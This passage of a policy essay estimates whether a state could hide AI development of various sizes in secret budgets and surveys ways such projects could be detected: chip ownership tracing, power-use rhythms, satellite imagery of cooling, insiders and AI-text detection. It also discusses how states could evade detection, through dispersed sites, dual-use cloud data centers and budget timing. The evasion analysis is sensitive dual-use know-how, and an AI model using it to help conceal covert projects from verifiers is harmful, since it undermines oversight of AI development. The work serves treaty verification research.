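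Suppose a state needs a one-gigawatt data center for five years. If it buys one, it pays $38 billion in the first year and $0.9 billion a year to run the site, or $42.5 billion in total. Epoch AI calculates that owning such a data center costs about $8.5 billion a year once the purchase price and the cost of capital are spread over the life of the equipment. If renting costs 50% more than that, the state pays about $12.8 billion a year, or $64 billion over the five years.

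Renting therefore costs about $21 billion more, but it reduces the first-year increase in spending from $38.9 billion to $12.8 billion. The National Reconnaissance Office made a similar trade-off when it paid for satellites one year at a time. A buyer who wants particular machines can also reduce the first-year increase by leasing them. Smalera mentions a reported $36 billion lease of chips for Anthropic, arranged to keep the debt off the company's balance sheet.

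### A test for whether a project fits

The yearly amount a state has to hide is:

yearly hidden need = (hardware cost ÷ years of purchase) + power + staff + upkeep

"Hardware" here includes the building. One gigawatt bought over four years, with $1 billion a year for staff, costs $9.5 billion + $0.9 billion + $1 billion, or $11.4 billion a year.

This cost can be compared with existing secret spending in the United States, which is about $113 billion for 2026 if you add the National Intelligence Program's request to the Military Intelligence Program's appropriation. That figure excludes secret weapons, so the full American black budget is probably larger.

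The second comparison is with the usual yearly change in the total. The appropriated National Intelligence Program rose or fell by an average of $3.3 billion a year between 2015 and 2025, and the Air Force department's classified lines grew by $4.2 billion between 2025 and 2026, so about $4 billion is a fair figure for the normal change. A project that is a small share of the total can still be too large by this measure. If secret spending went from $113 billion to $133 billion in one year, the new $20 billion would be only 15 percent of the total, but everyone who followed the budget would notice the increase.

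The second test matters mainly while spending is growing. A project that costs $20 billion a year raises the annual total only in its first year. After that, outsiders see no further change until the project ends.

### Three projects

The three examples below scale down Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt in proportion, which probably slightly understates the cost of the small projects. Staff numbers and pay are assumptions.

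**Adapting an existing model.** Suppose a spy agency takes a finished model and trains it further on intercepted messages or satellite images. It buys ten megawatts of servers for $380 million and employs 200 people at $500,000 each, including benefits and offices, for $100 million a year. Power and upkeep add about $9 million. If the agency buys everything in one year, it needs about $0.5 billion. A license for a commercial model might cost another $200 million, the limit of the Pentagon's 2025 contract with OpenAI, but the agency would pay nothing for a model that anyone can download.

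The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai show how cheaply a model some months behind the best can be built. Voronoi puts their total spending at about $0.32 billion and $0.31 billion. But according to Awesome Capital's *Compute costs more than talent in AI* (2026), MiniMax's figure covers nine months of 2025 and Z.ai's only six, so the yearly rates are about $0.43 billion and $0.62 billion. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* ranked Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best openly downloadable model for cyber tasks and put it at the level the best closed models had reached six or seven months earlier.

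Z.ai has probably spent more since then. Its computing cost about $380 million a year in early 2025. If that has tripled, as OpenAI's did, it is now about $1.1 billion a year, roughly the annual cost of owning 100 megawatts of computing capacity under Epoch AI's older cost model. A state would pay $3.8 billion to buy that capacity. It would also pay 500 staff $600,000 each a year and spend $90 million a year on power and upkeep. The total would be $4.2 billion if it bought all the hardware in one year, or $1.3 billion a year if it spread the purchase over four years.

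Suppose **matching the leading developers** takes four gigawatts and 2,000 staff at $1 million each a year. The hardware costs $152 billion, or $38 billion a year over four years. Power and upkeep add $3.6 billion a year and staff $2 billion, for a yearly total of about $44 billion. Four gigawatts is a guess, because nobody outside the companies knows exactly how much capacity each of them uses, but it is a reasonable one because the total falls between Anthropic's current computing bill and OpenAI's.

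| Project | Years of purchase | Yearly need | Share of the $113 billion total | Compared with a normal $4 billion change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapting a model | 1 | $0.5 billion | 0.4 percent | About an eighth |
| Adapting a model | 4 | $0.2 billion | 0.2 percent | About a twentieth |
| Some months behind | 1 | $4.2 billion | 4 percent | About the same |
| Some months behind | 4 | $1.3 billion | 1 percent | About a third |
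| Matching the leaders | 1 | $158 billion | 139 percent | 39 times |
| Matching the leaders | 4 | $44 billion | 39 percent | 11 times |

The first project would be easy to hide in any of these budgets. It costs less than the $600 million satellite Copper Finch, and an agency could list it under computer equipment.

The second also fits, unless the state buys all its hardware in a year when nothing else is changing. This estimate is rougher than the first, but even if the true cost were three times as high, spreading the purchase over four years would raise spending by only about $4 billion. The state might not need the project, since it could wait for someone to publish a similar model and adapt it. It would build its own mainly if it wanted a design that no rival could inspect, or if it did not trust a foreign model.

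The third project, matching the leading AI developers, would cost far more per year than anything the United States is known to have hidden in peacetime. The B-2 bomber cost about $65 billion in today's money while its budget was secret, but that was spread over most of a decade, at roughly $8 billion a year. The AI project would cost more than five times as much per year, and the secret budget would still have to pay for the satellites and agencies it already funds.

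### Does a state need less because it has no customers?

A commercial developer uses many of its chips to answer customers' questions. A secret project would have thousands of users rather than hundreds of millions, so it could leave out most of that capacity. This is a good objection to using company bills as a guide, and it makes a real difference to the third project.

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research in 2025 and $2.7 billion on other computing, mostly to serve customers. Research therefore took 60 percent of computing spending that year, but its share in 2026 is uncertain. In 2025 Anthropic spent about 60 cents on serving customers for every dollar of revenue. At that rate, its $17.0 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026 would have required $10.2 billion of computing, more than it spent on all computing that quarter. The cost of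 serving customers per dollar of revenue must have fallen, but no public figures show by how much.

If research uses half of the leaders' computing capacity, a state could match their research with two gigawatts. The hardware would cost $76 billion, and the yearly cost over four years would fall from $44 billion to about $23 billion. That is 20 percent of the total secret budget and still nearly six times a normal change in it.

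The saving is smaller than it looks for two reasons. First, researchers are becoming heavy users of AI themselves. The same Epoch AI collection reported in October that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, which write and test software, was doubling roughly every month, measured at customer prices. A secret project without enough chips to run its own agents would fall behind on research too. Second, the state would presumably want to use the model once it had one, for example to read intercepted messages in bulk.

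Anthropic's revenue covered 97 percent of its $17.5 billion in operating expenses in the third quarter. A state would avoid the cost of serving customers, but it would also have no revenue from them. Its research might cost half as much as Anthropic's whole business, but taxpayers would have to pay for nearly all of it, and the state would have to hide that spending in its budget.

### Slower purchases and falling prices

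A state can lower the yearly cost by buying more slowly. If it spread the third project's hardware purchases over eight years, it would need about $25 billion a year. Halving the price of hardware would have the same effect. Either way, the increase would be about six times the normal change.

Slower buying also has a drawback that the formula leaves out. Under an eight-year plan, the project would have only an eighth of its machines after the first year, and the oldest would be out of date before the newest arrived. Epoch AI estimates that owning one gigawatt costs $7 billion a year if the computing equipment lasts seven years, but $13 billion a year if it lasts three. A project that has to keep up with the best developers can't assume the longer life.

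A state also cannot reach the frontier gradually by adding a normal-looking amount each year. If it raised the project's annual budget by $4 billion every year, it would reach $44 billion in the eleventh year. The leading developers' computing bills have been tripling or quadrupling annually. Even if that growth slowed to 50 percent a year, the target would rise from $44 billion to more than $220 billion in four years, by which time the secret project would be spending $16 billion a year.

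The state could instead cancel other secret programs and leave the total unchanged. This is plausible for a few billion dollars, especially when an old satellite program is ending anyway. Freeing $44 billion would mean cutting almost two-fifths of all American intelligence spending. The published total might look normal, but the soldiers, officials and legislators who used the missing intelligence would want to know what had happened to it.

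Falling costs make AI spending easier to hide for a state that is content to stay behind the frontier. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the cost of a given level of AI performance on five sets of test problems has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023. At that rate, a task that costs $100 million today would cost about $53 million after three months and $8 million after a year. This is the price of using AI models, so it does not show that new models become 13 times cheaper to develop each year. But an agency that wanted a fixed ability, such as translating intercepted calls as well as the best model could in 2026, would find the cost easier to hide every year.

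But costs rise for an agency that always wants the best AI. New AI computing capacity doubles every nine months worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, so even a very large secret computer soon becomes ordinary. A hidden budget that matched Anthropic's in 2024 would pay for only a small part of what Anthropic uses now.

### What the Pentagon asked for in public

The US Defense Department's open budget request for fiscal 2027 includes $29.5 billion for an "AI Arsenal", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*. The money would pay for data centers at several sites, built to the standard for the most sensitive classified work, and for the first AI supercomputers inside them. At Epoch AI's price, $29.5 billion would buy almost 0.8 gigawatts, which is far more than the second project needs and about a fifth of the hardware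 for the third.

Published accounts of the request give different sums. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding the President's FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War* lists $58.5 billion for AI and for networks that connect the armed forces' sensors and weapons. Of this, $46 billion is for a "sovereign AI arsenal" over several years. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* reports a single line of $4.2 billion for "Sovereign Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure". These sums probably overlap, so adding them would count some of the money twice.

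The arsenal money depended mostly on mandatory spending, which Congress provides through laws other than the yearly appropriations bills. The Pentagon's $1.45 trillion request assumed that Congress would provide $350 billion in mandatory spending through a reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority. All of the $4.2 billion line was to come from that bill.

In June, Senate appropriators made another such bill for defense less likely (Novelly, 2026, *'A terrible risk'*). That month the White House sent Congress an emergency request for $87.6 billion, including $67.1 billion for defense. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, pointed out that the request contained no dedicated money for AI software. The nearest item was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy", without further detail. Lackey's company sells such software to the military,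 as the article acknowledges, but the absence of a dedicated line is easy to check.

The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticized the administration for putting core priorities into one-time spending. It noted that the Pentagon had committed only half of the money from the previous reconciliation law almost a year after Congress passed it. The committee moved nearly $69 billion of the requested mandatory spending into its regular bill. A summary from the committee's Republicans identifies most of it: $40.6 billion for missiles and other munitions, $9.4 billion for the Golden Dome missile defense program and $5.7 billion for the F-35 fighter. That leaves about $13 billion. Even if all of it went to AI computing, the bill would cover less than half of the $29.5 billion.

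A state that wants hundreds of thousands of AI chips may find it easier to ask for the money openly and keep only the chips' use secret. The B-2 was partly hidden in the opposite way, since the public knew about the bomber but not its yearly cost. If Congress paid for the arsenal, taxpayers would know roughly what the data centers cost but couldn't tell which models the Pentagon was training in them. A secret training project there would have to hide only its spending on staff and perhaps on its share of the electricity, at most a few billion dollars a year. The disadvantage is that legislators can refuse an open request, as Congress's reluctance shows.

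### An increase nobody has explained

The second test assumes that a large increase attracts attention. The Military Intelligence Program's 2027 request is $50.0 billion, which is $16.4 billion, or 49 percent, higher than the 2026 request. This increase did attract attention, but it also shows how little outsiders can find out once they notice one.

By the formula above, $16.4 billion a year would pay for about 1.5 gigawatts of AI data center bought over four years, with $1 billion a year for staff. The same money could instead pay for 27 satellites like Copper Finch. The published figure doesn't make either use more likely than the other. The Department of War said that it would release no other figures or program details, and that publishing the total did not endanger any classified activity.

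Part of the increase may reflect wider growth in military budgets. The Department of the Air Force's whole request, open and secret, is 33 percent higher than its 2026 budget, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. If the Military Intelligence Program had grown at that rate from the $30.9 billion Congress appropriated for 2026, it would be about $41 billion. Growth at that rate would not account for the remaining $9 billion of the request.

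This weakens the second test in years of rapid growth. An extra $4 billion would stand out in a quiet year, but not when the Air Force department's classified lines also rise by almost $20 billion. A secret AI project would therefore be easier to hide if it started during a general military buildup. The Manhattan Project had this advantage on a much larger scale.

### How large could a national project be?

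Published cost estimates for a national AI project far exceed what these budgets could hide. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) considered an American effort that received the same share of the economy as the Apollo moon program at its peak, or about $244 billion a year. That would be enough to support a training run by the end of 2027 using about 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

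The Manhattan Project gives a lower figure. In its peak year it took 0.4 percent of gross domestic product (GDP), according to the Congressional Research Service. The Senate committee puts its $1,073 billion defense bill at 3.22 percent of GDP, which implies an economy of about $33 trillion, so 0.4 percent would now be about $133 billion. That is three times what it would cost to match the leading developers at the four-year rate, and more than the United States spends on all its intelligence agencies.

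So the country could afford such a project, and it once hid one that took a similar share of the economy. But it hid that project amid the spending of a world war, and today $133 billion would be about an eighth of all defense spending. An estimate of what a national project could cost is therefore a poor guide to what a secret one could cost.

### Russia, where the secret budget is large and the economy is small

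Russia's economy is less than a tenth the size of America's at market exchange rates, but its original budget for 2025 included 12.1 trillion rubles of classified spending, or about $148 billion at 82 rubles to the dollar. Most of it paid for the war in Ukraine.

Adapting a model would cost about $0.2 billion (16 billion rubles) a year, and building one some months behind the best would cost about $1.3 billion (110 billion rubles) a year. Even the larger sum is less than 1 percent of Russia's classified spending, and less than a fifth of what Cooper found hidden under "Social policy" in the 2026 budget.

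Matching the leaders, at $44 billion a year, would cost Russia about 3.6 trillion rubles, or 30 percent of its classified spending. Russia comes closer than the United States to passing the second test. If its spending in early 2026 is a reliable guide, its classified total will grow by about 5 trillion rubles this year, so an increase of 3.6 trillion would not seem unusual.

Russia's difficulty would be finding the money. The project would take about 1.7 percent of its GDP, compared with 0.13 percent of America's, and nearly a quarter of its military spending during a major war. The Russian figures assume that it could buy AI chips at American prices. Under export controls, it would probably have to pay smugglers more, which would raise the yearly cost.

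Most governments have neither Russia's war budget nor America's economy. Suppose a country has a secret budget of $5 billion that usually changes by 5 percent, or $250 million, a year. The cost of adapting an existing model, spread over four years, would just fit within that usual change. Building a model some months behind the best would cost about a quarter of the secret budget, and matching the leaders would cost almost nine times the secret budget.

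## If the budget line is hidden, what would still reveal a state AI project?

A state can hide an AI project under a false name in its budget, but it still has to pay for chips, buildings, electricity and several hundred people. The sellers keep their own records and have their own employees, so much of the evidence is outside the government's books. Where that evidence ends up depends on how the state pays.

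### What each way of paying leaves behind

Suppose a state wants to build an AI model some months behind the best, which takes 100 megawatts of computing, 500 staff and about $1.3 billion a year for four years. It could pay for the project in at least five ways.

If a secret appropriation funds the project, an agency buys the chips and runs the site itself. The public budget would show at most a slightly higher classified total, which in the United States normally changes by more than $1.3 billion from year to year. Suppliers would know more than the budget shows. The site would use roughly $60 million of electricity a year, so a power company would know it had a large new customer.

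An agency can also give a classified contract to an AI or cloud company. Some of this business is public. The Pentagon signed a contract with OpenAI in 2025, and Anthropic announced special models for US national security customers the same year. Secret payments are hard to see within a company's total revenue. Anthropic earned $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and at that rate a contract worth $1.3 billion a year would be about 2 percent of its revenue. US accounting rules require a company to disclose any customer that provides at least 10 percent of its revenue.

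A company can buy the machines with private capital if it expects the state to rent them. In November 2025, Amazon announced that it would invest up to $50 billion in AI data centers for the US government, with nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity (SiliconANGLE, *Amazon announces $50B investment to expand AI and supercomputing capabilities*, 2025). The plan works out to about $38 billion per gigawatt, which matches Epoch AI's figure for the price of an AI data center.

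The public knows about that $50 billion because Amazon announced it, though none of it is an appropriation. The announcement gives a single total for Top Secret, Secret and GovCloud capacity, the last of which handles sensitive but unclassified work. It doesn't mention any sum that agencies have promised to spend. Outsiders can tell that secret agencies will have much more computing power for AI, but not whether they will use it to train a model or to sort satellite pictures.

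The government pays its share of the cost later, as rent. At Epoch AI's estimate of $8.5 billion a year to own one gigawatt, Amazon would need about $11 billion a year to cover its costs. If government customers filled the new data centers, they would eventually have to budget at least that much in total, though many of them would be civilian agencies with open budgets.

State loans and investment funds leave traces in banking statistics and company share registers. Craig Kennedy found Russia's war loans in the central bank's tables, and China announced its national AI fund. These records show that money went to an industry or a company, but in them a loan for a secret model looks much like a loan for an ordinary data center.

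A project that uses existing computers leaves the weakest financial trace. Amazon has run a Top Secret cloud region since 2014, and an agency that already rents machines there could start a training project without a new purchase. The cost would be included in its cloud bill or, like the outside support for the National Reconnaissance Office, in another organization's budget. Other users of the same machines might notice longer waits.

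Researchers disagree about how useful a money trail is. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect a covert AI project to leave a substantial one, and suggest that intelligence agencies watch purchases of chips, raw materials and data center parts. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) treat financial audits only as a supplement to stronger checks, because an organization can forge its documents. Their working paper for RAND, an American research organization, draws on published studies and 18 expert interviews.

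The two views concern different records. An auditor who examines a project's own books relies on the project to keep them honestly, while an intelligence agency that looks at purchases can also use the sellers' records. Baker and colleagues also suggest checking whether the stated use of computing is plausible. An AI company that claimed to use $1 billion worth of computing for weather simulations, for example, would deserve suspicion. Neither group tested its proposals on a real hidden project.

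### Losses on programs without a name

Companies that sell shares to the American public have to tell investors about large losses, even on programs they are not allowed to name. The largest US defense contractor, Lockheed Martin (2026), reported that it lost $1.7 billion on classified programs in the last quarter of 2024. After tax, the losses reduced that quarter's profit by $1.3 billion, to $527 million.

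One secret program in Lockheed Martin's aircraft division had lost $1.8 billion by the third quarter of 2025, according to Defense Daily's *Lockheed Martin Takes Fixed Price, Production Lot Charges on “P958” Program*. An outsider could learn from this that the program existed, which division ran it and that it was going badly. Defense Daily asked whether it was the SR-72, a hypersonic drone the Air Force may one day use, but the company did not call back. This guess is weak for the same reason as the Aurora theory: a real sum doesn't identify an aircraft.

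These losses become visible because accounting rules require a contractor to record the whole expected loss, called a "reach-forward loss", as soon as it expects a job to cost more than the agreed price. Suppose a company agrees to build a secret AI data center for $4.0 billion and later expects to spend $4.5 billion. It reports a $500 million loss that quarter, perhaps years before it finishes the work. Investors see the loss but not the $4.0 billion price. If the data center costs $3.9 billion, they see nothing unusual, so the accounts mainly reveal secret programs that cost more than the agreed price.

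Company accounts don't reveal every overrun on a secret program. Under a cost-reimbursable contract, the government pays the contractor's costs, including overruns, so the company records no loss. Such contracts brought in 40 percent of Lockheed's sales in the second quarter of 2026, and 74 percent in its space division, according to Lockheed Martin's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report to the US financial regulator. Many of them were for open programs, but a secret satellite built on the same terms could go far over budget without causing a loss in the company's accounts.

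The quarterly report also helps a reader narrow down where a loss occurred. It lists $1,615 million of reach-forward losses on "select programs" in the first half of 2025 and none in the first half of 2026. In the second quarter of 2025 the aircraft division lost $98 million, and the division that includes helicopters lost $172 million. Both were profitable a year later, so the program losses were probably in at least those two divisions. The report doesn't separate secret programs from open ones in the $1,615 million, so it would be a mistake to count all of it as black spending.

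Shareholders can sometimes sue over secret programs when taxpayers cannot. William Richardson could not sue over secret CIA spending as a taxpayer because he had suffered no personal injury, but people who buy shares and lose money can claim one. In July 2025 investors sued Lockheed over alleged misstatements about classified programs, according to *Legal Proceedings, Commitments and Contingencies*, a note in the company's accounts. Such a case could reveal more about when a program got into trouble, although the government can still keep the program's purpose secret.

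Company accounts are a weaker check for AI. Lockheed makes 70 percent of its sales to the US government, so losses on one secret program can wipe out most of a quarter's profit. The largest cloud and chip companies earn most of their money from other customers, so a $500 million loss might be too small for them to report separately.

### Counting chips

In 1954 the economist Armen Alchian used share prices to infer that lithium was the fusion fuel in the new hydrogen bomb. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (Atkinson and O'Bryan, 2026) cites this as an example of how secrets leave traces in public data. The method works best when the secret customer accounts for a large share of its supplier's sales. A state AI project might account for a small share of sales at Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips.

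Studies of AI computing usually count in H100s, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that 1.5–2 million were shipped in 2024. A state that bought 100,000 would have taken 5 to 7 percent of them, but the estimate's range spans 500,000 chips, five times that purchase. Analysts can therefore use sales figures to set an upper limit on how many chips all customers together might have, but not to detect one hidden customer, particularly as Nvidia sells many chips through server makers.

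Ownership records are more useful. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributed 1.1 million to China without naming the owners and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these. Their rough judgment is that around a million would remain unaccounted for.

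A million chips is still a useful yardstick for the three projects described earlier. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts each. At that rate, the projects would need:

| Project | Computing power | H100s needed | Compared with a million unaccounted chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapting an existing model | 10 megawatts | 8,000 | Less than 1 percent |
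| Some months behind the best | 100 megawatts | 77,000 | About 8 percent |
| Matching the leading developers | 4,000 megawatts | 3.1 million | About three times as many |

The figures are approximate, because newer chips use more power and each does the work of several H100s, but the differences between them are still large enough to matter. If the estimate of a million chips is about right, they would be too few to match the leading developers, while either of the smaller projects could easily run on a fraction of them.

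Tracing a chip establishes who owns it, but not who is using it. If an intelligence agency rented every machine in Amazon's new data centers to train a secret model, the chips would still be recorded as Amazon's. Chip records are therefore much better for finding secret stockpiles than secret uses of known chips.

### Power and buildings

An H100 chip alone uses up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts. The rest of each server brings the total to about 130 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten use a rounder figure of about 10 megawatts for 10,000 chips. Both figures are estimates calculated from Nvidia's specifications, not measurements at a working site.

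A power company would notice a customer drawing ten megawatts, but that alone wouldn't identify an AI project. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate, probably an undercount, that between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide were larger than ten megawatts. Smelters, paper mills, chip factories and large hospitals also use power around the clock. So do cryptocurrency mines, of which the US government had identified 137 in the United States, with an average capacity of about 75 megawatts. Someone with a list of large electricity customers would have many candidates and would need another clue.

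Cooling equipment could reveal a hidden AI data center. A data center with 10,000 H100s fits in a fairly small building but needs the kind of cooling equipment usually found on much larger ones, and satellites can photograph that equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten report that a satellite image classifier Joshua Clymer built in 2025 found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size.

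This was a real but small test. The four data centers it missed had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts, and the sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the true detection limit could be anywhere in that range. The test also covered only ordinary data centers that nobody had tried to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out deliberately hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they think the upper end would be difficult to hide. They add that intelligence agencies may have better methods than public researchers.

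A search of a whole country could also produce many false alarms. If a classifier checked 50,000 large buildings and wrongly flagged 1 percent of them, analysts would have to investigate 500 innocent sites along with any secret one.

Epoch AI has combined satellite pictures with permits and company documents to locate the largest AI data centers. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it had found the buildings that held 15 percent of leading AI chips and traced 78 percent of the chips to an owner. Sales and ownership records have so far covered far more of the world's AI computing than pictures have, though this comparison slightly understates what satellites could find, because Epoch AI looked only for very large sites.

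Once observers have found a site, they may be able to tell from its power use whether it is training AI. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, roughly once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents software that follows this rhythm even when it drifts, using a technique from sonar and the search for gravitational waves.

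They tested the software on simulated power readings, each five minutes long. When the simulated operator did not try to hide training runs, the software detected at least 96 percent of them and raised a false alarm in 1 percent of the readings without one. At that rate, a site with no training runs would set off about three false alarms a day. With a full day of readings, the software detected at least 87 percent of the runs the operator tried to disguise, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent.

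Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real AI data center, so they tested the method on their own model of one. Other machinery with a similar rhythm can cause false alarms. The method also needs a meter at the site that takes at least two readings a second. Treaty inspectors might install one, but a journalist or a foreign analyst could not.

### Insiders

People who know about a project can reveal its purpose, which chips and power lines usually can't. To see how many people might know, Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in AI developers' publications. OpenAI named 287 for GPT-4, Meta named 529 for Llama 3 and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for Gemini. The developers defined contributors differently, and the lists probably leave out many technicians, builders and suppliers' employees.

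The chance of a leak depends on how many people know and how discreet they are. If each person independently has a probability *p* of revealing the project in any year, then:

chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(people × years)

If each of 500 people has a one in a thousand chance of revealing the project in any given year, the chance of a leak within four years is 86 percent. If each person's chance is one in ten thousand, it falls to 18 percent. Nobody knows the right value for a secret AI project. The calculation also assumes that everyone is equally likely to talk, although a state would choose its staff for loyalty and tell many of them very little. Most of the 120,000 people on the Manhattan Project did not know what they were making.

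*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists whistleblowers first among ways to find covert AI projects. It proposes anonymous channels, asylum for whistleblowers and their families, and rewards like those of the US financial regulator, which has paid informants more than $2 billion since 2010. That program works because the government wants the information and protects those who provide it. In a secret state project, the government is the employer, so an informant might have to turn to a legislature, a court or another country. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective whistleblower programs are.

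Researchers dropping out of public view can also be a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and concluded that they were working on a bomb. Scher estimates that the people who can advance frontier AI number in the thousands or tens of thousands. If there are 10,000 and a secret project hires 500, one in twenty will have changed jobs, and their former colleagues would probably notice. A project that adapts an existing model would need fewer well-known researchers and be less conspicuous.

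Both clues may weaken. Baker et al. and Scher expect AI systems to take over more of the research, which would mean fewer people have to know about the project. Builders and maintenance workers would still see the site, but they might not know what it was for.

### AI-written text in government documents

US agencies have to publish lists of how they use AI, but the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt. Atkinson and O'Bryan looked instead for signs of AI writing in documents that governments publish anyway.

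They collected 3,068 documents from four American and six Chinese sources. The 2021 documents provided a baseline from before AI chatbots were common, and the rest dated from 2024, 2025 and the first four months of 2026. A commercial detector called Pangram divided each document into passages and estimated what share of the text AI had written.

In 2021 the share was close to zero for every source. By 2026 it averaged 7 percent for the Chinese sources and 5 percent for the American ones. The error ranges were wide (2–12 and 1–11 percent), so the study doesn't show that one government uses more AI than the other. China's internet regulator (13 percent) and science ministry (11 percent) were among the highest Chinese sources. *Military Review*, a US Army journal, had 10 percent. Four of the ten sources showed a statistically significant sign of AI writing.

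Documents from the White House science office showed no sign of AI-written text, but its 2026 sample contained only five documents. Atkinson and O'Bryan warn that editing can fool AI detectors and that few independent researchers have checked how accurate Pangram's detector is in Chinese. Pangram helped pay for the study, though independent evaluations had rated its detector highly.

This test used real documents, unlike the simulated power readings, but it measured whether officials use AI, not whether a state is building it. An army officer who drafts an essay with a public chatbot produces the same signal as one who uses a secret model. The method could at most show that an agency uses AI it hasn't reported, which would be a reason to ask who paid for it.

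A detector that could recognize particular models would be more useful, and Atkinson and O'Bryan call this the most important improvement. If an agency's text matched no public model, it might have come from a secret model or from a modified public one. The most secret agencies also publish very little text to examine.

### Is frontier AI too large to hide?

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with supporting analysis, argues that chip purchases and data centers could still reveal a hidden state AI project. Even classified programs probably bought their chips through channels that investigators can trace. A data center with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much power as a small city, and satellites can detect its cooling equipment, its heat and the transmission lines that supply it. Barnett and Scher (2025),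 in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, likewise think that countries can probably see a good deal of each other's AI projects while training takes many thousands of advanced chips, but they warn that this could change.

The opposing case is that some of the work requires little computing. Scher cites a finding that researchers had developed about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing than eight H100 chips provide. No known method could reliably find every group of eight chips in the world. But an idea that works in a small experiment often fails in a large model, so researchers who want to advance the frontier eventually need far more than eight chips.

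Dispersed computing is a more serious problem for observers. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could train a large model together. Each site would draw about 6.5 megawatts, and the satellite test had no examples in that range. This is one reason they would track chips rather than look for secret data centers. Dispersal doesn't make the project cheaper, though. The state still has to buy at least as many chips and deal with more landlords, power companies and technicians, so purchases and people would still leave evidence.

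The two cases come partly from the same people. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute helped write both the draft treaty and the works that describe how detection could fail. The institute favors an international halt to frontier AI, which would be hard to enforce if states could cheat undetected. Its researchers therefore have reason to hope detection works, which makes their doubts more credible.

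Most of the disagreement disappears once the project's size is specified. There is a strong case that a state trying to match the leading developers with its own secret machines would be noticed. It would need about three million chips, which is three times the one million that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to stay unaccounted for after further tracing, and most of the 4.5 million that Epoch AI has not yet matched to a named owner. The case is much weaker for a state that would accept a model some months behind the best. Its chips could come from the one million unaccounted for, and a 100-megawatt site would be visible but might not stand out.

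Even the largest AI projects would be harder to detect at dual-use sites. Outsiders can know that a data center exists, who owns it and how much power it uses without knowing that a secret agency is training a model inside. Amazon's announcement already puts them in roughly that position. For such sites, the best evidence would come from insiders, or from a meter the owner had agreed to install.

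As chips become more efficient, a state that wants only a fixed amount of computing needs less power. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that computing per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, the work of 100,000 H100s, which takes 130 megawatts now, would need about 32 after three years and less than 10 after about five and a half. A state that tried to keep up with the leading developers would still need more power every year.
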